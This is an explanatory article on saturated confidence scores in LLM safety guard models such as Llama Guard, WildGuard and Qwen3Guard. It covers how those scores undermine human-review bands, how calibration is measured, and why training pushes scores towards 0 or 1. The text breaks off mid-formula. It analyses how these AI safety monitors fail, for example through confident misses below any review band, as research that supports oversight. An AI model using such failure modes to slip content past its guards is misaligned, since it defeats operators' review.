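# Saturated confidence scores in AI safety classifiers and what they do to human review

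## What does a safety classifier's score mean, and why do reviewers need a middle band?

Companies use safety classifiers, also called guard models, to check whether a chatbot prompt, a chatbot response or a social media post breaks a safety policy. The classifier gives each item a score between 0 and 1 for "unsafe". The operator typically allows items with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends those in the range between, called the middle band, to a human reviewer.

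Many current classifiers produce almost no scores in the middle band. Their scores cluster near 0 and 1, a condition known as saturation. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found 99.8% of one guard's scores at the two ends. Saturation is not necessarily a fault, since a perfect classifier would also output only 0 and 1. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) observes that well-calibrated models tend to produce scores near the ends whenever the two classes are easy to tell apart. Saturation does damage when errors and borderline cases receive extreme scores, because the operator acts on those cases without anyone looking at them.

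### From two answer tokens to one number

Some classifiers return scores directly. OpenAI's free moderation service, described in its guide *Moderation*, returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score for each of 13 harm categories. In the guide's sample output, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and about 0.0000002 for sexual content. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions.

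Guards built from language models return words instead of a score. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one of Meta's language models on inputs with four parts: a list of policy categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds the codes of the categories violated. *TWGuard* (2026) notes that varying the threshold requires recovering a score from the probability of the first output token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

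That probability exists because a language model computes an unbounded raw value for every token in its vocabulary before it writes one. The usual method takes the raw values for the two answer tokens, $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$, ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and normalises:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

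The difference between the two raw values is therefore the log-odds of the score, ln(p / (1 − p)). A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and 4.6 gives 0.99. Beyond that, larger differences barely raise the score. Log-odds of 6 and 12 both round to 1.00 at two decimals, although the raw values are twice as far apart in the second case.

Developers calculate scores differently, so the same number can mean different things. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3 and "safe" 0.1, with the rest spread over other words. Normalising over the two labels gives a score of 0.75, while using the raw first-token probability gives 0.3. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the two-label score and keeps the full-vocabulary one as a control. *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all likely tokens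 that contain "yes" or "no", so that variants with a capital letter or an extra space still count towards the label. *ShieldGemma* (2024), from Google, divides the log-likelihoods of the two answers by a temperature T and adds a constant α to the numerator and 2α to the denominator. With T = 1 and α = 0.1, no score could rise above 0.92, but Google's published results use α = 0, which reduces to the plain two-label formula.

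However an operator computes it, the score is at best the probability that a case breaks the policy. It does not measure severity, so a certain but trivial violation can score 0.99. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had annotators sort cases into five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme, and then drew the line between safe and unsafe at a strict, a moderate and a loose position. They refitted each safe/unsafe guard's threshold for each position and measured its F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful cases caught. Even with refitted thresholds, the F1 of Qwen3Guard, a widely used open guard, was 19.2% lower on prompts under the loose policy than under the strict one.

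### Two thresholds and a fixed number of reviewers

The standard way to act on a score is to set two thresholds. In Muric and Minton's notation, the system automatically allows a case that scores below τ_l, blocks one that scores at least τ_u, and refers everything in between to a person. *Customize Thresholds for Model Classifications*, from the documentation of the moderation vendor Hive, gives an example for one class of image in which scores above 0.9 lead to deletion and scores from 0.7 to 0.9 lead to review. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla prompts, refuses a prompt when the unsafe score is at least 0.43. It sends any other prompt to review if the most probable class has a probability of 0.55 or less. If the classifier gave one class a probability near 1 for every prompt, no prompts would go to review.

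Large platforms work similarly. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a review team. Ofcom, the British regulator, found in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) that services may remove content immediately when a classifier is confident enough, while other flagged items wait for a moderator, sometimes in a long backlog. Automation has since grown, but Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) still reserves the most complex and high-impact decisions for people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says human reviewers are kept because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it.

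If a score p is the probability of harm, the better of the two automatic decisions, allow or block, is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). That is 0.5 for a case scored 0.5 and 0.01 for a case scored 0.99. Muric and Minton conclude that an operator with a fixed review budget gets the most correct decisions by reviewing the cases closest to 0.5. They assume that scores are calibrated and reviewers never err, and they count both kinds of mistake equally. An operator who is more worried about missed harm than wrongful blocking would move the review band towards lower scores.

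Suppose a service handles 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful. Ten reviewers, each working eight hours at 25 cases an hour, can review 2,000 cases a day. That rate is roughly how fast Ding and colleagues' annotators labelled cases from scratch. They managed about 90 an hour when a language model proposed the labels, so the capacity figure is only a rough estimate. The table shows how two invented classifiers might score the day's traffic, with the number of harmful messages in brackets.

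| Score | Well-spread classifier | Saturated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 95,000 (10) | 98,350 (250) |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1,600 (30) | 450 (30) |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 1,000 (60) | 100 (10) |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 1,600 (240) | 300 (50) |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 400 (280) | 100 (65) |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 300 (280) | 50 (35) |
| above 0.99 | 100 (100) | 650 (560) |

Even well-spread scores lie mostly near 0 when only 1% of messages are harmful, because calibrated scores must then average 0.01. The two classifiers differ in how they score the few percent of messages that are doubtful. With a single cutoff at 0.5, each flags 800 messages, 660 of them harmful, for an accuracy of 99.5% and an F1 of 0.73. A benchmark that reported only those figures would show no difference between them.

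A review queue can. Suppose the reviewers never err, and compare three settings of the thresholds.

| Allow below / block from | Well-spread: reviews | Harm missed | Wrongly blocked | Saturated: reviews | Harm missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 / 0.90 | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 400 | 290 | 105 |
| 0.05 / 0.90 | 3,000 | 40 | 20 | 500 | 280 | 105 |
| 0.01 / 0.99 | 4,900 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 250 | 90 |

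At the first setting, the well-spread classifier sends reviewers exactly as many messages as they can check in a day. They find 520 harmful messages, the system blocks another 380 automatically, and 100 get through. With five more reviewers, the service could lower the bottom threshold to 0.05 and catch 60 of those 100. The service knows how many reviewers each threshold change would require.

With the saturated classifier, adjusting the review band has little effect. The same ten people receive 400 cases, a fifth of what they could handle, while 290 harmful messages go out. Widening the band to run from 0.01 to 0.99 still leaves half their day empty and 250 harmful messages unreviewed below it. The operator could fill the spare hours with 1,000 messages from the bottom of the scale. But if the scores there don't rank the messages any further, this amounts to a random draw from 98,350 messages,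 and the reviewers would find two or three harmful ones.

A lower threshold helps only if scores in the bottom group still separate harmful messages from harmless ones. If the harmful messages were mostly at 0.008 and the harmless ones at 0.0001, a threshold of 0.005 would send the harmful ones to review, and saturation would be little more than an awkward choice of scale. If both kinds have the same score, the score no longer contains the information needed to separate them. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) states the general rule that once a confidence score has lost the relevant distinction, neither a new threshold nor another function of that same score can recover it.

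Saturated scores also make the problem hard for the operator to see. Muric and Minton's formula for expected missed harm adds up the scores of all cases below the lower threshold. If the 98,350 lowest scores average 0.0001, the formula predicts about 10 harmful messages in that group, when there are actually 250.

### Calibration and ranking

In that example, the forecast was wrong because the scores were badly calibrated, and the draw was random because the ranking had been lost. Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Ranking is the order in which the scores place the cases. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*,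 argue for treating calibration and ranking as separate tasks, and six cases are enough to show why.

| Case | Truth | Ranks well, badly calibrated | Calibrated, no ranking | Perfect | Saturated, two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| B | harmful | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| C | harmful | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| D | harmless | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| E | harmless | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
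| F | harmless | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful–harmless pairs in the right order | | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9, all tied | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9, 4 tied |
| ECE | | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Brier score | | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |

The badly calibrated classifier with the good ranking gives a harmless message 0.94, which would alarm anyone who took the score at face value. Yet a threshold of 0.965 sorts all six cases correctly. The classifier that answers 0.50 every time is perfectly calibrated, because half of the cases are harmful, but no threshold can separate its harmful cases from its harmless ones. The last two columns are equally saturated, and a reader can tell which is dangerous only by checking the scores against the labels.

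Real guards can also rank cases well while giving unreliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard ranks unsafe cases very well, as measured by the area under its precision–recall curve, but that its probabilities were much less reliable than those of LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own guard. Qwen3Guard was also more often wrong with a confidence above 90%, and these confident errors do the most harm in review.

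The table's ECE is the expected calibration error, the most common summary of calibration. To compute it, a researcher divides the range of confidence into M equal bins, usually 10 or 15. For each bin B_m the researcher takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, then averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

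Confidence here means the probability the classifier assigns to its verdict. A two-class version bins cases by their unsafe score and compares that score with the share of harmful cases in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so a calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds. For a saturated classifier, the middle bars may represent only a handful of cases.

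ECE has a related weakness on ordinary traffic. When traffic contains little harm, a low ECE is weak evidence that the review band works. The saturated classifier in the workload example has an ECE of about 0.4 percentage points over the day, because nearly all messages are harmless and nearly all of those score close to 0. Yet at the first pair of thresholds, it misses almost three times as much harm as the other classifier.

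The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the score p_i and the outcome y_i, where y_i is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports it alongside ECE to check that the findings do not depend on one metric. Because the Brier score mixes calibration with ranking, it can mislead someone who cares about review. In the six-case table, the classifier that ranks the cases perfectly gets the worst Brier score, although it needs only a better threshold.

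The risk–coverage curve comes closest to what a review team experiences. It shows how the error rate among automatically handled cases changes as more of the least confident cases go to people. Coverage is the share of cases that stay automatic, and selective risk is the error rate on them. For an image classifier, Geifman and colleagues found a risk of about 0.29 at full coverage and 0.06 at half. Na reports a similar drop for a safety guard with smoother scores, whose error fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when it referred the less confident half of its cases.

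The area under this curve, AURC, condenses it into one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for a finite set of N cases:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

Here R_(i) is the error rate among the i most confident cases. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that the result depends on how often the classifier errs overall and how well its confidence ranks the errors. If the operator sets cases aside for review in random order, the curve is flat on average and review does not lower the error rate among the remaining cases.

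The formula assumes that no two cases have the same confidence, which can be far from true for a saturated classifier. In the last column of the six-case table, every verdict has confidence 1, so the order of the cases is arbitrary. AURC is 0.09 if the two errors come last and 0.65 if they come first.

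## How saturated are the scores of current safety classifiers?

Several research groups have measured the calibration of safety classifiers, and most report expected calibration error (ECE). A high ECE does not show that scores cluster near 0 and 1. Scores can be extreme, coarse or overconfident, and each of these properties needs its own measurement.

### Extreme, coarse and overconfident scores

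Extreme scores lie close to 0 or 1. Researchers can measure them by counting the cases that score, for example, below 0.01 or above 0.99. Coarse scores take only a few distinct values, so many cases tie. Researchers can measure coarseness by counting the distinct values or by calculating the share of harmful–harmless pairs with tied scores. Scores are overconfident when average confidence exceeds accuracy. ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy but ignores its sign, so it also captures underconfidence. *Safety Reconstructed* therefore adds an overconfident error rate, the share of all cases that a guard gets wrong with a confidence above 90%.

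Log-odds can still separate cases whose scores all round to 1.00. For this reason, *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, records the log-odds of each yes-or-no verdict from a language model. But software can hide these differences. The server in this study returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, and for 84–99% of the verdicts by Google's Gemma model, the losing word ("yes" or "no") was not among them. A check of 153 cases against the full vocabulary recovered the missing probabilities, which had a median of about 10⁻¹⁰. An operator who saw only the top 100 tokens would see ties between cases that the model's full output would separate.

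Scores can also cluster far from either end of the scale. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Ferrer et al., 2026), language models graded answers and stated their confidence. Confidence scores from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, clustered between 0.7 and 0.9. Fewer than 1% were below 0.6, so a rule that sent everything below that threshold to a person would have sent almost nothing, even though hardly any scores were extreme.

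### The first systematic audit

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic audit of guard calibration. Liu and colleagues ran nine open guards on twelve public datasets. All nine guards can judge responses, and six can also judge prompts. Because each guard and dataset has its own list of harm categories, Liu and colleagues reduced all labels to safe or unsafe. They computed scores with the two-label formula and ECE with 15 bins.

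Every guard's average ECE was above 10%, the study's threshold for poor calibration. WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The original Llama Guard averaged 28.5% on prompts and 22.7% on responses.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the confidence of Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the prompts of the WildGuardMix test set, and most predictions fell between 90% and 100%. A chart like this groups scores of 0.92 and 0.9999 in the same bar, but a review band that ran up to 0.95 would send only the 0.92 to human review. The audit is therefore better evidence of overconfidence than of saturation.

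Liu and colleagues list MD-Judge and both versions of Nvidia's Aegis-Guard as exceptions that were not overconfident. Yet Aegis-Guard's average ECE on prompts was 22.0% in its permissive version and 22.7% in its defensive one, almost the same as the 22.9% of Llama Guard 2, which they list as overconfident. Quite different distributions of scores can produce a similar ECE.

The Llama Guard models mostly erred towards "safe". On the WildGuardMix prompts, the original Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless prompts and missed 60.9% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 still missed 34.9%. This matters to a review team because harmful prompts that a model confidently scores as safe fall below any review band.

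Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. Liu and colleagues split 540 responses to jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by which of ten chat models wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on responses by Llama 2 to 49.4% on responses by Solar. They suspect that guards trained on a single model's responses perform poorly on responses from other models. The evidence is mixed, since WildGuard was trained on a more diverse set and its ECE still ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. Each group held only 33 to 69 responses, spread over 15 bins, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

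By contrast, all nine guards had an ECE of 0.0% on responses from GPT-4, because GPT-4 had plainly refused the harmful requests. The guards most likely gave every refusal a score near 0 for "unsafe" and were right each time, and saturation of that kind causes no problems for a review team.

Two further probes used inputs with almost no content. In one, Liu and colleagues gave the guards either a blank space or the word "unsafe" as the prompt and recorded the probability they assigned to "safe".

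| Guard | Blank prompt | The word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% |

They conclude that a single word can make many guards confidently predict "unsafe", but in the table only Llama Guard and the permissive Aegis-Guard changed their verdict, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 2 stayed firmly at "safe". A blank prompt is harmless, so high confidence that it is safe is not an error. The blank-prompt scores show how strongly each guard favors one verdict when it has no text to classify.

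In the other, more worrying probe, Liu and colleagues replaced the responses to 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts with blanks and had the Llama Guard models classify the responses. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. All the responses were blank and could not contain harm, so the difference came from the prompts, although the verdict should have depended on the response.

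### Guards released since the audit

Newer guards that predict a verdict directly are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* compares several of them on seven benchmarks, and the table gives their average ECE and negative log-likelihood (NLL). NLL is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the guard gave to the correct answer. It penalises confident errors heavily, since an error with q = 0.1 adds 2.3 and one with q = 0.0001 adds 9.2.

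| Guard | Average ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 11.8% | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 |

Llama Guard 4 has a higher ECE than its predecessor and an NLL of 1.69. A guard that always gave a probability of 0.5 would have an NLL of ln 2, or 0.69, so by this measure Llama Guard 4's probabilities are worse than no information. But its Brier score is 0.127, about half that of the guard that always gives 0.5. Both results are possible if Llama Guard 4's scores are very extreme when it is wrong. If a classifier's scores are all near 0 or 1, its Brier score is roughly its error rate. An error rate of 12.7% and an NLL of 1.69 would mean that, in a typical error, Llama Guard 4 gave the correct answer a probability of about two in a million. A smaller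 number of even more extreme errors could produce the same average.

*Safety Reconstructed* also fed prompts to the guards a tenth at a time. Existing guards' scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious fragment appeared. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" was enough to cause the jump. Middle scores were rare even when a guard had received only part of a prompt.

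The most direct count of extreme scores is Na's figure of 99.8% for GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. When Na limited it to flagging 1% of harmless cases, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. If its scores had still ranked cases well beyond the second or third decimal, a threshold such as 0.9999 could have met that limit while losing less recall. The scores therefore seem coarse near the top as well as extreme. Na's own guard, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3% and a slightly higher F1 on responses (77.3 against 76.6), so accuracy at this level does not require saturated scores.

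*SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) reports another encouraging result, for a video guard whose fast screening stage passes uncertain videos to a slower one. The screener is a probe, a small classifier that reads a larger model's internal activations, and it sorts videos into six kinds of harm and a safe class. Its ECE was 0.054. It gave 67.4% of videos a confidence of at least 0.9, and 94.9% of those verdicts were correct. That left about a third of the videos for a closer look, the kind of middle band that review needs.

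The result may be too favorable because Nahin and colleagues measured it on 644 videos that they had also used to select the training data, keeping only examples that tended to improve predictions on those videos. On a separate test set of AI-generated videos, the screener's average accuracy over the seven classes was 73.1%. Errors in 5.1% of the automatically handled videos, about 22 of the full set of 644, also went unreviewed because the screener's confidence was high.

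At the other extreme, a confidence rating can carry no information. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *LiteSearch-VL*, used GPT-5 to judge whether AI agents had answered factual questions correctly, and asked it to rate its confidence as 0, 1 or 2. It rated all 12,400 verdicts 2. They point out that comparing a short answer with a reference is usually easy, and that language models tend to rate their own confidence near the top of any scale. Counting an additional experiment, three of 14,400 verdicts contradicted themselves about whether an answer was partly correct, and GPT-5 rated those 2 as well. The task was not safety moderation, where borderline cases should be more common, so the study shows that stated ratings can saturate, but not how often this happens in safety classifiers.

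### How the test data affect ECE

Published ECEs are hard to compare, even for the same guard and dataset. On ToxicChat's chatbot prompts, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 14.5% for Llama Guard 3, while *Safety Reconstructed* reports 7.7%. For WildGuard, the figures are 19.8% and 8.0%. Differences in instructions, binning or the handling of long texts could explain the gaps. Some papers also measure calibration differently. *ProbGuard* (2026), for example, scores the first few tokens of a response and compares the result with an estimated risk instead of a label. A gap of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one guard is better calibrated than another.

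A more basic problem arises when every item in a dataset has the same label. HarmBench Prompt holds 239 harmful prompts and no safe ones. The share of harmful items is then 1 in every bin, so the two-class version of ECE reduces to

$$\text{ECE} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

where p_i is the unsafe score. A guard that answered 1 to everything would have a perfect ECE and would block every harmless message in real use. For a saturated guard the formula gives roughly the miss rate, because each caught prompt adds almost nothing and each missed prompt adds almost 1. Liu and colleagues' results follow that pattern loosely. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 missed 49.8%, 11.3% and 2.1% of these prompts, and their ECEs were 68.1%, 30.3% and 8.8%.

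Two of the seven prompt datasets in the audit, HarmBench Prompt and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful items. Removing them from the averages changes the ranking.

| Guard | Average ECE, all 7 datasets | Average ECE, 5 mixed datasets |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% |
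| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% |

WildGuard drops from first place to second, behind the permissive Aegis-Guard, and the gap between best and worst shrinks from 14 points to 5. The guards are still poorly calibrated on the mixed datasets, but much of the apparent difference between them came from how many harmful prompts each caught.

Contextual calibration, one of the corrections that Liu and colleagues tried, shows the weakness. It divides the probability of each label by the probability that the guard gives that label for a blank input. Since WildGuard rates a blank prompt 99.5% safe, the correction multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 199, which turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench Prompt, which looks like near-perfect calibration, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where about 69%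 of the prompts are harmless.

Datasets with only harmless items have the reverse problem. *Safety Reconstructed* includes PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 6.8% of them and had an ECE of 7.0%. Without PHTest, Llama Guard 4's average ECE rises to 13.7% and Qwen3Guard's falls to 12.2%, so the two swap places at the bottom of the table. Pooling harmful and harmless items does not solve the problem, because a low error on one class can hide a high error on the other. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones.

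The Brier score has the same limitation, as a standard way of splitting it shows. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses this decomposition to separate calibration error, called reliability, from resolution, which measures how well the scores tell outcomes apart:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

Here ȳ is the share of harmful items, and resolution is the variance of that share across bins. If all items are harmful, the share is 1 in every bin, so both resolution and the last term are zero. Ranking harmful items above harmless ones then cannot improve any guard's result.

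Mixed benchmarks have a different drawback, because they contain far more harm than ordinary traffic. Suppose that half the items in a benchmark are harmful and that 90% of the items scored 0.9 are harmful, so that score is perfectly calibrated. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. If only 1% of real messages are harmful and nothing else changes, the odds of harm at that score are 9 × 1/99, or a probability of about 8%. The guard ranks messages exactly as before, but an operator who relied on the benchmark's calibration would expect 90 of every 100 messages with that score to be harmful, when only about 8 would be.

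Disputed labels can make a guard look overconfident when it is only following a different policy. A guard that applies its own rules perfectly, always with a confidence of 1, will have a measured ECE of 10% if a dataset's annotators disagree with those rules on one item in ten. This may explain part of the gap between WildGuard's 5.0% on XSTest, a set of prompts with fairly clear answers, and its 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data. Some labels are also wrong. Nahin and colleagues found several errors in a random sample of SafeWatch, the video dataset from which they drew their training examples. Policy disagreements are harder to correct, as Ding and colleagues showed by refitting thresholds. An ECE measured against someone else's policy therefore includes both confidence errors and policy disagreements, and operators can separate them only with labels made under their own policy.

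## Why does fine-tuning push scores to 0 or 1, and can training prevent it?

Labels shape a guard's scores long before anyone measures its calibration, because the guard learns by reproducing them. Developers usually make a guard by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on labelled examples. The standard measure of error in this training is cross-entropy, another name for negative log-likelihood (NLL). For one example with score p and label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the loss is

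$$L = -\bigl[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

Training adjusts the model's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. With z for the log-odds behind the score, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - y$$

For a harmful example, the slope is p − 1, which is negative at every score below 1. Training therefore keeps raising the log-odds after the verdict is right. The table tracks one harmful example. The last column assumes its log-odds start at 0 and rise at a rate equal to the push.

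| Log-odds | Score | Loss | Upward push (1 − p) | Training time from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 | |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 100 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | about 9,900 |

The push toward 0 or 1 weakens as training continues but never stops. Each additional nine in the score, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, takes about ten times as long as the one before, so the log-odds grow with the logarithm of training time.

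Conflicting labels can stop this growth. Suppose the same message appears ten times in the training data, labeled harmful seven times and harmless three times. The average slope is then p − 0.7, which is zero at a score of 0.7, or log-odds of 0.85. Cross-entropy therefore produces extreme scores only when the text predicts the labels almost perfectly.

### Separable data

In a real model all examples share the same weights, so they cannot move independently. But if some setting of the weights puts every training example on the correct side, the data are separable, and multiplying all the weights by a larger number always lowers the training loss. No finite setting minimises it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved how the weights w of a linear classifier then behave over training time t:

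$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

Here ŵ is the fixed direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The remainder ρ(t) grows at most as fast as log log t, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded.

The same growth in the weights makes errors on new cases worse. If the direction ŵ misclassifies a new harmful message, larger weights might take its log-odds from −1 to −2 to −4, which raises its loss from 1.3 to 2.1 to 4.0. Soudry and colleagues showed this effect in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes.

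| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 400 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights (norm) | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Error on training images | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Error on held-out images | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Loss on held-out images | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

The network became more accurate while its probabilities got worse. A developer who chose the version with the fewest held-out errors would have picked the one with the worst held-out loss. Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger image network, whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose. They also found that deeper and wider networks were less well calibrated, but said they could not claim that size was the cause.

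Later results complicate the link between model size and calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found in 2021 that in some newer families of image models, calibration worsened so slowly on unfamiliar data that the loss of accuracy mattered more. Among guard models, *Safety Reconstructed* measured an average ECE of 19.8% for the smallest version of ShieldGemma, 11.9% for the middle one and 16.1% for the largest.

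The theorem can't be used to predict how close a particular guard's scores will get to 0 or 1. It covers only linear classifiers and a few special cases of deeper networks, and developers often fine-tune for only a few passes over the data. Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, converged to a different direction in one of Soudry and colleagues' examples. But the lack of a finite minimum comes from the loss and the data, so changing the optimiser does not remove it.

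Growth along a fixed direction also preserves the ranking. If every log-odds doubles, the scores move toward 0 or 1 but the cases stay in the same order, so this kind of saturation only compresses information. Training can worsen the ranking when it changes which cases get the larger log-odds, and whether it does depends on the labels and the loss.

Cross-entropy training tends to push a guard's scores toward 0 or 1 until its confidence matches its accuracy on the training examples. Suppose a guard gives each of its training verdicts log-odds of 6 in favor of that verdict, a confidence of 0.9975. Scaling up all the log-odds slightly lowers the loss on each correct verdict and raises it on each wrong one, but the change is e⁶, or about 403, times as large for a wrong verdict. The two effects balance when about one training verdict in 404 is wrong, which is the error rate implied by a confidence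 of 0.9975. If the guard makes no errors on the training examples, there is no such balance point to stop the growth, and the guard will score new messages with the same confidence even if it gets 12% of them wrong.

### How safety data become easy to separate

Safety training sets often leave out the labeller disagreement that would keep scores away from 0 and 1. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one such set of more than 1.19 million prompts and responses, partly from human annotators and partly from language models. Several versions of Qwen labelled the items that had no labels, and the team combined their outputs by voting. The voted labels reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels.

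A label set by majority vote doesn't record how the voters split. If seven of ten voters call a message harmful, the guard trains on y = 1, just as it would if all ten had. Training then pushes the score toward 1 instead of 0.7, the share of voters who called the message harmful. Developers who drop items without a clear majority also remove the training examples that most need a middle score.

The team also wrote pairs of synthetic prompts with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to keep the guard from treating "make" as a sign of danger. The prompts in each pair differ by a single word, so a guard can tell them apart with near certainty. The team used a base model (one without safety training) to generate unsafe responses, because safety-trained models rarely produce them. If the safe responses come mostly from other models, a guard could partly separate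 safe from unsafe responses by writing style.

In a final stage, the team split the data in two, trained models on one half and used them to correct the labels of the other, with a larger Qwen model as teacher. This reduced annotation errors. It probably also made the labels more predictable from the text, which helps accuracy but removes another limit on confidence. The report includes no calibration measurements, so we can't tell from it how much each step contributes.

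The verdict format also pushes scores toward 0 or 1. When the answer is a single token, cross-entropy raises the logit of the correct token and lowers the logits of all others, including the opposite verdict. An annotator might say "probably unsafe, but it depends who is asking". The guard has to answer in one word, so it can express doubt only by spreading probability across the verdicts, which the training labels never reward.

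### Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts

Some guards are trained with reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an answer receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

This reward pushes harder towards the extremes than cross-entropy does. Take again the message that 70% of annotators call harmful, and suppose that each training label comes from one annotator chosen at random. If the model answers "unsafe" with probability p, its expected reward is

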